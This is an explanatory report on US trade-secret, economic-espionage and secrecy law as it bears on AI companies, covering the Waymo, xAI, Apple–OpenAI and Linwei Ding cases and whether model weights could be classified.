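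The best-known earlier case of this kind is Waymo's 2017 suit against Uber. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. Waymo's suspicions grew when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Waymo first listed 121 alleged secrets and took eight to trial. The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to a related crime.

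If Waymo had won, the court could have ordered Uber to stop using the secrets and pay damages. Damages cover the owner's loss, plus any gain to the defendant that the loss doesn't already include. If neither is a good measure, the court can award a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what a licence would have cost. For willful and malicious misappropriation, it can award up to twice the damages on top of the original amount, so a $10 million loss could cost a rival $30 million. It can also make the defendant pay the owner's legal fees, or make the owner pay the defendant's if the owner sued in bad faith.

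The DTSA also lets a judge order a device seized before the defendant hears of the suit. Judges rarely do this, because the company must show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order. The DTSA gives people immunity from all these remedies for confidentially reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government official.

### Inevitable disclosure and California's refusal

In some states, a company can get a court to block a former employee's new job, even without evidence that she took anything, if the job is so similar that she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets. This is called the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that made William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, wait several months before starting a competing job at Quaker. He knew PepsiCo's plans for sports drinks, and the judges also doubted his candour about the move.

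There is a reasonable case for the doctrine. An engineer who uses a remembered recipe leaves no download for investigators to find, and by the time its effects appear in a rival's product, her former employer has already been harmed. But the doctrine restricts her because of what she knows, even if she has behaved honestly, so it weighs most on the most experienced people. It can also work like a noncompete agreement that she never signed and was never paid to accept.

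California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine because it would restrict employees as a noncompete does. The state has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872, and in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) an appeals court held that the doctrine would in effect bring them back. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles such cases, possessing a secret is not enough to prove misappropriation in California, and the owner must show that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. Since most leading US AI developers are based in California, their engineers can usually move directly to a competitor.

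The DTSA takes a middle position. A judge may restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just because of what the person knows, and may not override a state's ban on noncompetes. The order against Li is consistent with this. It temporarily kept him away from generative AI, but it was based on evidence about files and would end once xAI confirmed that the files were gone.

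### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. In September 2025 it sued over the departure of eight employees, alleging that OpenAI had recruited them to obtain its secrets. Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code while they were dealing with the same OpenAI recruiter over the messaging app Signal.

Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI received or used the code. xAI's earlier success against Li made the case harder, since an engineer who never started work at OpenAI could hardly have used xAI's secrets there.

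xAI's lawyers replied that they could not have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement until discovery. The objection has some force, because a careful recruiter would not leave instructions where an outsider could find them. Yet if a wave of departures and a few copied files were enough to open a rival's records, companies could use weak suits to inspect each other's plans. In March, Lin refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more facts, holding that it should have investigated before it sued.

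The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it on June 15, this time without permission to try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that such a request did not imply that OpenAI wanted anything confidential. A contrary ruling might have exposed any employer to a lawsuit for holding an ordinary technical interview. xAI's separate suit against Li was still open at the time.

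If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that its code affected OpenAI's models. In older industries, the product itself may be evidence of copying. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a start-up demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left its rival WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed this independently so quickly, and the judge granted an injunction. Beck Reed Riden point out that a sudden advance is weaker evidence of copying for AI models, because developers often release new capabilities and even they can't fully explain what produced them. A rival that absorbs a training recipe without keeping the file may therefore face little legal risk, much less than the engineer who copied it.

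### Apple's case against OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple filed a lawsuit concerning consumer devices against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's hardware chief.

*Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* (Tilo, 2026) details Apple's claims against Liu, Tan and OpenAI. Apple says Liu kept a company laptop when he left in January, then found a security flaw that let him into Apple's internal storage and downloaded dozens of confidential files while designing hardware for OpenAI. It alleges that he also coached a colleague on copying files without alerting its security team. It accuses Tan of using secret project names to question job candidates about unreleased products and of asking them to bring components to interviews. It also says OpenAI misled a supplier into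 using Apple's metal-finishing methods for OpenAI's benefit.

OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. OpenAI has said it has no need for Apple's secrets and that Apple is treating ordinary interviews as theft. That defence worked against xAI, though the interviews Apple describes are less ordinary. Interviewers routinely ask candidates to explain past work, but asking for a circuit board from an unreleased product would be hard to defend if Apple can prove it happened.

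Apple has expanded its claims. In August it said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. By December 1 it had listed 481 alleged secrets, as Dent (2026) reported in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*. If the case goes the way Waymo's did, a jury will hear about only a small fraction of them.

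Judge Edward Davila said at an October 14 hearing that he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) also reports that he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device holding its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the company wanted to examine only a few of the roughly 400 people who had moved.

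On October 16 Davila approved an agreement between the companies that made a ruling on the injunction unnecessary. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the relevant devices and accounts. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement does not decide whether anyone took a trade secret. Apple still gained much of the practical protection it wanted within about three months. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

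On November 27 OpenAI countersued over an employee who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and then returned to Apple. OpenAI alleges that he sent himself more than a hundred confidential files about its devices and presented its plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information and calls the claims a distraction (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims either.

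More broadly, OpenAI alleges that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, gives them no orderly way to separate their files when they leave, and continues to access some of those accounts afterwards. OpenAI says Apple can then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (countersuit, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026).

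If OpenAI is right about these practices, they could weaken Apple's claim that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Many honest employees would also be leaving with old work files they never meant to keep, and some might turn down jobs at competitors for fear of a suit. But that would not rebut the most serious accusation against Liu, that he entered Apple's systems and downloaded files after he left.

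### What economists have measured

Economists have studied trade-secret law by comparing US states that changed their rules at different times. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), Ivan Png found that stronger protection under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with higher research spending, mainly at larger companies and in high-technology industries. This supports the usual argument that such laws encourage companies to invest in discoveries by letting them expect to keep the benefits.

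In *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018), Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared inventors in states whose courts accepted inevitable disclosure with inventors elsewhere, and found that the doctrine reduced innovation as measured by patents. They thought the likelier explanation was that inventors had less reason to build a reputation through patents once other employers found it harder to hire them. The data did not support the most obvious alternative, that inventors who can't change jobs stop spreading ideas.

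Both findings can be correct. Png measured spending, while Contigiani and colleagues counted patents. A company that finds secrecy safer may spend more on research and patent less of it, and Contigiani and colleagues found that this shift explained part of the decline. The papers also studied different laws. The Uniform Act gives owners a remedy for misappropriation, whereas the inevitable disclosure doctrine can restrict someone who has done nothing wrong.

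The doctrine seems to keep people in their jobs. Png and Sampsa Samila found in a working paper that engineers and scientists moved less after courts ruled in its favour. Research on noncompetes, which restrict movement more openly, suggests that they also reduce innovation. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei estimated in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023) that a typical increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years. Noncompetes also cover many people who have no secrets to take. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) cites an OECD report that found them even in low-wage occupations.

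None of these studies counted disclosures. Job changes are a convenient substitute because they appear in employment and patent records, but an engineer can change jobs without passing on any secrets, or email a recipe to a rival without changing jobs. If moves fall by a tenth after a state strengthens its law, the number of stolen files might have fallen by half or not at all. The law may have mainly discouraged moves by cautious people who would have taken nothing.

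### What a lawsuit cannot do

An injunction can't restore a secret that has already spread. After programmers posted code online that could unlock encrypted DVDs, the film industry's licensing body won an injunction against one of the people who had republished it. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned the order because the code was by then so widely available that it was probably no longer a secret. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if its model weights, the numbers that training produces, appeared on a public website. The person who first discloses a secret may still owe damages.

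Trade-secret law also does not give an owner exclusive rights to an idea. A rival may use the same training recipe if it worked it out independently or learned it by studying a product it had lawfully obtained. It is less clear whether the law allows distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its model's abilities, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Fraud can count as improper means, but Anthropic would still have to identify a secret in answers that it sells to the public.

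Trade-secret law is harder to use against journalists than against rivals. In 2004 two websites that covered Apple, PowerPage and AppleInsider, published details of an unreleased device for recording music. Apple sued the unknown sources and tried to get their names from the publishers and the company that handled PowerPage's email. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to allow this. It held that the state's protections for reporters covered online publishers, and that federal privacy law barred the email company from handing over the messages. The judges also rejected Apple's argument that publishing a trade secret could not be legitimate journalism.

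Under the ruling, Apple could still sue whoever had leaked the details. But Apple had not questioned its own employees under oath, and the court held that it had to try harder to find the source that way before turning to the reporters.

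## The Economic Espionage Act and criminal theft of trade secrets

An engineer who takes her employer's files when she leaves can lose her next job and some money in a lawsuit, but imprisoning her for taking them requires a criminal prosecution. Until 1996, federal prosecutors relied on fraud statutes and a 1934 law on stolen goods to bring such cases. The stolen-goods law was a poor fit for copied information because nothing physical had gone missing. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made theft of trade secrets a separate federal crime.

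### Two offences and what each must prove

The Act contains two offences, in sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18. For either, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information was a trade secret, defined much as in a civil suit, and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, received or possessed it without permission. Neither offence requires the defendant to have passed the secret to anyone, so an engineer can commit either by uploading a file to her own account.

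| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | The defendant intended an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner |
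| Link to commerce | Not required | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum for an individual | 15 years and a $5 million fine per count | 10 years and a $250,000 fine per count |

Foreign benefit is the hardest element to prove. A company counts as part of a foreign government only if that government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or directs it. Selling a secret to a private Chinese start-up is therefore ordinary trade-secret theft unless the seller intended or knew that the sale would benefit the Chinese government.

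The first section 1831 case to reach a jury, in 2009, shows the difficulty of proving intent to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors accused two California engineers, Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, of taking chip designs and seeking money for a start-up from a Chinese government technology programme. Entrepreneurs who apply for state funding may just want the money, without meaning to help the state. The jury acquitted the engineers on some counts and could not agree on the others, which prosecutors later dropped.

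### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national with US permanent residence, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres used to train its AI models. He began talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. On May 21 he uploaded 129 files to a personal account. The fullest account of his case is The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), by a reporter who covered the trial.

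He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. By April 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors said that 105 of them contained trade secrets. These included details of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

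Ding knew roughly what the law protected. When Rongshu's chairman asked in August 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. By then he had accepted Rongshu's offer of about $14,000 a month but still worked at Google.

In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded a company, Zhisuan. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, he listed a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors said was fake. In November he appeared on stage in Beijing with a slide that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

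Google noticed nothing until early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, and then it found only 66 files. An investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

Google's security staff later told the jury that they had missed the rest because their software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day and recognised sensitive documents by authors' names and folder labels, which Ding's copying and pasting had removed. An intern had also been swiping Ding's badge at the office while Ding was abroad.

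Someone outside Google then told the company about the Beijing presentation. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. Google contacted the FBI on January 5, and agents broke down his door the next morning.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts under each section, one for each category of secret. His lawyers told the jury that he had kept notes for his own use. There was no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. Their expert doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors replied that he uploaded more files when investors asked for technical details, and that the documents would let him skip much of the design work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI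 Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

Prosecutors relied mainly on events in late 2023 to prove foreign benefit. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing power, and had courted state-controlled organisations. On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

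On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft convictions. There was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). This was mostly because he finished copying in April 2023, and the evidence of his dealings with state bodies began that September. At a hearing in May, Chhabria had called it "too great a leap" to infer the earlier intent from the later meetings.

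Prosecutors pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his account to his own computer. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the files by then, and that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports.

Under the ruling, section 1831 still does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Before the trial, Chhabria had rejected the argument that it does, Courthouse News reported. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That disorganisation also helped Ding, because it made it harder to believe he had been working towards a deal with the state since 2022.

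The government still has a reasonable argument. A person who copies supercomputer designs while planning a company in China may well expect state customers from the start, and 12 jurors thought the defendant did. But they heard little direct evidence of what he was thinking when he copied the designs, so Chhabria's doubt was reasonable too.

Prosecutors may be able to avoid the problem in future by charging possession. In 2009 a judge convicted Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, over documents that agents had found in his house in 2006, regardless of when he had first obtained them. If prosecutors had charged Ding over what he possessed while he was pitching to state bodies, his intent in 2022 might have mattered much less.

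### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

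Ding's sentence was one day short of a year, which may matter more to him than the fine. Under US immigration law, a permanent resident convicted of theft and sentenced to at least a year is very likely to be deported. Chhabria's reasons for choosing that length are not publicly known, and Ding could still lose his residence on other grounds.

The sentence that federal guidelines recommend for theft depends heavily on how much money the owner lost or the thief meant to take. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the proper range was zero to six months because Google had lost nothing. They also cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. Measuring harm this way favours a thief caught early, because a document worth a great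 deal to a competitor may add little to the sentence if nobody has used it yet.

Ding has appealed his convictions, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage verdicts, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026). If the government wins, the court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial, and Ding would face a new sentence.

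On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Treasury put all five on a list for measures that do not freeze assets, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) says the order does freeze their US assets. MiraclePlus was sanctioned for putting seed money into Zhisuan, and the sanctions do not establish that it took any of Google's files.

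The law behind the sanctions, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, came into force in January 2023. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, an Australian working for a US defence contractor, stole eight hacking tools from his employer.

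Sanctions can reach investors and buyers abroad whom a US court can't, and the government can impose them without persuading a jury. They probably do little to deter engineers, but they may make foreign investors more careful about where a founder's technology came from. China's commerce ministry called the measures "egregious" and promised an unspecified response.

### Sentences under the Act

| Person | What they took or sought | Conviction | Sentence |
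|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Jet-engine technology from GE, for Chinese intelligence | Trial, both sections | 20 years |
| Dongfan Chung | Boeing documents on spacecraft and rockets | Trial, section 1831 | More than 15 years |
| Chenguang Gong | More than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology | Guilty plea, section 1832 | 46 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Turbine technology from GE | Trial, conspiracy under section 1831 | 2 years |
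| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving files | Guilty plea, section 1832 | 18 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI infrastructure files | Trial, section 1832 | 1 year minus a day |

The longest sentences went to people with close ties to a foreign state. Xu was an intelligence officer, and Chung had worked for China for decades. But a conviction under section 1831 does not guarantee a long sentence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) upheld Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage, for which he received two years, much less than Gong received for ordinary trade-secret theft. Gong's files were about defending the United States against missiles, which probably explains much of the difference.

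Some people serve even less than these figures suggest. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*) but received a presidential pardon before he went to prison. Xu went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024, about six and a half years after his arrest. In 2026 an Israeli citizen who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip designs was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

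The best counts of prosecutions come from the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim. In a 2021 study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, he examined 190 cases against 276 people from 1996 to 2020. That is about eight cases a year, compared with the thousand or so civil suits. The comparison overstates how much crime goes unpunished, because many of those suits are commercial disputes that no prosecutor would pursue.

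Kim's earlier article, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), covered 187 defendants charged from 1997 to 2015. The great majority were convicted of some offense. Those with Chinese names received an average of 25 months in prison, and those with Western names received 11. Ding's term was close to the average for defendants with Western names and about half the average for those with Chinese names.

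### Why few thefts reach court

A company has to notice a theft before it can report one, and even then it may prefer to handle it privately, as Google did in its first inquiry. Once prosecutors take over, the company can't settle or drop the case. Its staff may also have to explain their failures in public, as Google's security managers did when they described at Ding's trial how he had got past them. A company that sells in China also worries that Beijing will retaliate.

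American courts often cannot reach foreign buyers or evidence. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or beneficiary is overseas. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and with economic espionage, and none has stood trial. American authorities caught Xu only because GE cooperated with the FBI, which lured him to Belgium, a country that extradites to the United States.

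As in leak cases, a trial can expose the secret. The Act requires judges to protect confidentiality and lets the government immediately appeal an order to reveal a secret. But defendants have a right to dispute that the information was secret or valuable, and Ding's lawyers asked the jury to test each of the 105 documents. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid this dispute by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, because a federal appeals court held in 1998 that those charges don't require proof that the information was a real trade secret. This works for stings, in which agents offer harmless papers to a buyer, but is less useful against an insider who has already copied the real ones.

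### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute people who stole secrets for China. It soon expanded to cases about whether university scientists had disclosed their links with Chinese institutions to US funding agencies.

Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of the programme's cases in 2021 and found 77, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. That conviction rate makes the programme look worse than it was, since many of the defendants who had not been convicted were abroad or still awaiting trial.

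Individual cases provide better evidence of wrongful prosecution. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, was the first academic to go on trial under the programme. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had used false information about Hu, the jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022, a year after arresting him. An appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction against Franklin Tao, a Kansas chemist, in 2024. None of the three was charged with stealing trade secrets.

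In a 2018 article on cases brought under the Act before the programme began, Kim found that about 21% of defendants with Chinese names were never proved guilty of a serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. The size of the gap suggests that prosecutors were more willing to charge Chinese defendants on weak evidence, although Kim inferred ethnicity from names and a dropped charge does not prove innocence.

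The programme's defenders answered that its caseload matched the threat. John Demers, who led it, told the Senate in 2018 that China was involved in more than 90% of the department's state-linked economic espionage cases since 2011. That figure partly reflects where investigators had been looking. Still, juries convicted Xu and Zheng on detailed evidence, and the programme had a much better record in trade-secret cases than in cases over grant forms.

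The Biden administration ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, said he had found no sign of bias in its decisions, but that its name and grouping of cases had created a harmful impression of bias. In a survey of 1,304 Chinese American researchers by Yu Xie and colleagues, published in 2023, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were not a random sample, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, but many scientists who had stolen nothing evidently felt threatened.

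The Wire China describes Ding's case as the kind the department wanted to bring after 2022, involving brazen copying and a critical technology. His lawyers nevertheless argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### What a would-be thief can learn from Ding

Ding made himself much easier to catch by advertising Google's technology in public while he still worked there and then returning to California. If the outside tip had come ten days later, he would probably have been in Beijing. A thief who made the same copies and sold them quietly to one buyer abroad would have avoided the event that alerted Google. Companies may since have improved their software to catch pasted text.

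His prospects were much worse once he was detected. Google had logs of what he had copied, and the jury took only about an afternoon to reach a verdict. Before he was sentenced, he had already been through an armed search of his home, the loss of his passport and more than two years of criminal proceedings. Other defendants may spend that time in jail. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that in October 2026 a court ordered a former OpenAI engineer, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, to stay in custody.

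Suppose an engineer in Ding's position saw a 20% chance of being caught and convicted, and expected the same sentence as his if she were. Her expected prison term would be about ten weeks. Under MiraclePlus's standard terms of $300,000 for 7% of a company, Zhisuan was worth about $4.3 million on paper. Someone who believed in that valuation might well take the risk, though few start-ups turn their paper value into cash.

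A year in prison is not trivial, and if Nagin is right that the first months of a sentence deter most, a much longer term would add little deterrence. The threat is weaker on detection than on punishment. Restoring the espionage counts on appeal could add years to Ding's sentence, but that would do little to deter an engineer who expects her employer to miss the copying.

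## When state secrecy law can reach a private AI developer

Linwei Ding copied designs for the machines that train some of the world's most advanced AI models, but all 14 charges against him concerned Google's trade secrets, and none was under the Espionage Act. The US government had no power to classify these commercial files.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if its release would threaten national security and the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. Officials can't classify the weights or training methods of a model that a company trained with its own money for its own customers, even if the weights might be dangerous in the hands of a foreign army. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information, so an agency doesn't control a model just by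 taking an interest in it.

A president could widen this rule by executive order, without Congress. But a classification marking alone doesn't make it a crime for an engineer without a security clearance to disclose the information. A prosecutor would still need a statute that covers her, and the broadest candidate is the Espionage Act.

### Could model weights be national defense information?

The Espionage Act does not explicitly require that national defense information belong to the government. As Mulligan and Elsea explain, a jury decides whether information relates to the national defense. Jurors could well conclude that releasing a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them would help a foreign power.

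The main argument against this reading is that courts have also considered whether the government guarded the information. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had drawn on magazines, trade exhibits and conversations with people in the industry, and the court reasoned that the armed forces had not tried to keep any of this secret. AI developers guard their weights, but *Heine* does not settle whether a company's precautions count when the government has taken none.

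The Act also forbids passing information to anyone "not entitled to receive it". Government rules specify who may see classified information, but no such rules exist for a commercial model. Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness too, and an engineer could plausibly say she did not know that her employer's training methods were defense secrets.

These objections are strongest when someone leaks to a newspaper. An engineer who secretly sold model weights to a foreign intelligence service could hardly claim she saw no harm in it. But prosecutors could charge her under the Economic Espionage Act without arguing over what "national defense" means, so they have little reason to test the broader theory.

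### Four clearer routes

| Route | Whom it binds | Maximum prison term | Publication | Foreign researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | The company and its cleared staff | Usually 10 years per count, under the Espionage Act | Only with the agency's approval | Mostly excluded, because clearances normally require US citizenship |
| Restricted data on nuclear weapons and materials | Anyone who has the data | Life with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation; 10 years with reason to believe it will | Unlawful with that intent or belief, and a court can block it in advance | Need government authorisation |
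| Invention secrecy order | The inventor and anyone else who knows of the order | 2 years | Unlawful while the order lasts | The inventor can't tell them about it without permission |
| Export controls | Anyone who sends or reveals controlled technology to a foreign person | 20 years per violation | Usually lawful, because the main rules exempt published information | May need a licence, unless they are permanent residents |

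### Government contracts and classified tests

A company that takes on classified work agrees to the government's security rules, and the contract specifies which information is secret. Staff who need that information must obtain clearances and sign the government's nondisclosure agreement. Their duty covers only the classified work, so a cleared engineer can still discuss her employer's commercial model as far as the company allows, and foreign colleagues can keep working on that model.

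A company's commercial model does not become classified merely because an agency buys access to it. If the company trained a version on secret intelligence reports, that version would probably be classified, because its output might reveal the reports' contents. The company would then need separate computers and a separate team for it.

Government tests can also produce secrets about a private model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The government can classify the results of such tests because it produces them.

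Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, makes this kind of secrecy more likely. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for 30 days before release. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a law firm's summary, says this access comes with confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements. A developer's staff might therefore know that their model had failed a test but be unable to tell the public which test.

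### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

Most information is public until the government classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear secrets. Under the Act and its 1954 successor, data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy are "restricted data" unless the government has declassified them. People call such data "born secret" because, as Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains, the data are secret from the moment someone creates them, even in a private laboratory.

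The government tested this power against the press in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had worked out the bomb's basic design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that March. The Supreme Court had refused to block the Pentagon Papers eight years earlier, but Warren saw two differences. The Pentagon Papers were mostly history, whereas Morland's article might help a country build a bomb sooner. The Atomic Energy Act also specifically allowed injunctions. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in November. No appeals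 court decided whether the First Amendment lets the government silence someone who has worked out a secret independently.

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover ordinary AI research, because a method for training a language model is not nuclear data, but it could cover a model's answers. If a model used public physics to produce an unpublished nuclear weapon design, the design could be restricted data even though no official had ever seen it. The company might not recognise that the design was restricted, since the people qualified to tell it would be bound by secrecy.

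Congress could write a similar law for AI, and researchers might then face the same confusion as nuclear scientists did after 1946. Those scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss, according to *Born secret*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, and some asked for detailed lists of subjects that were not secret. AI researchers would probably find the boundary harder to see, because the same method may improve both a translation tool and a cyberweapon.

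### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to inventions developed without government money. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how the US patent office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to the relevant agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

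The current list of subjects is classified, and the 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats, so applicants may have little warning. They can appeal and ask for compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

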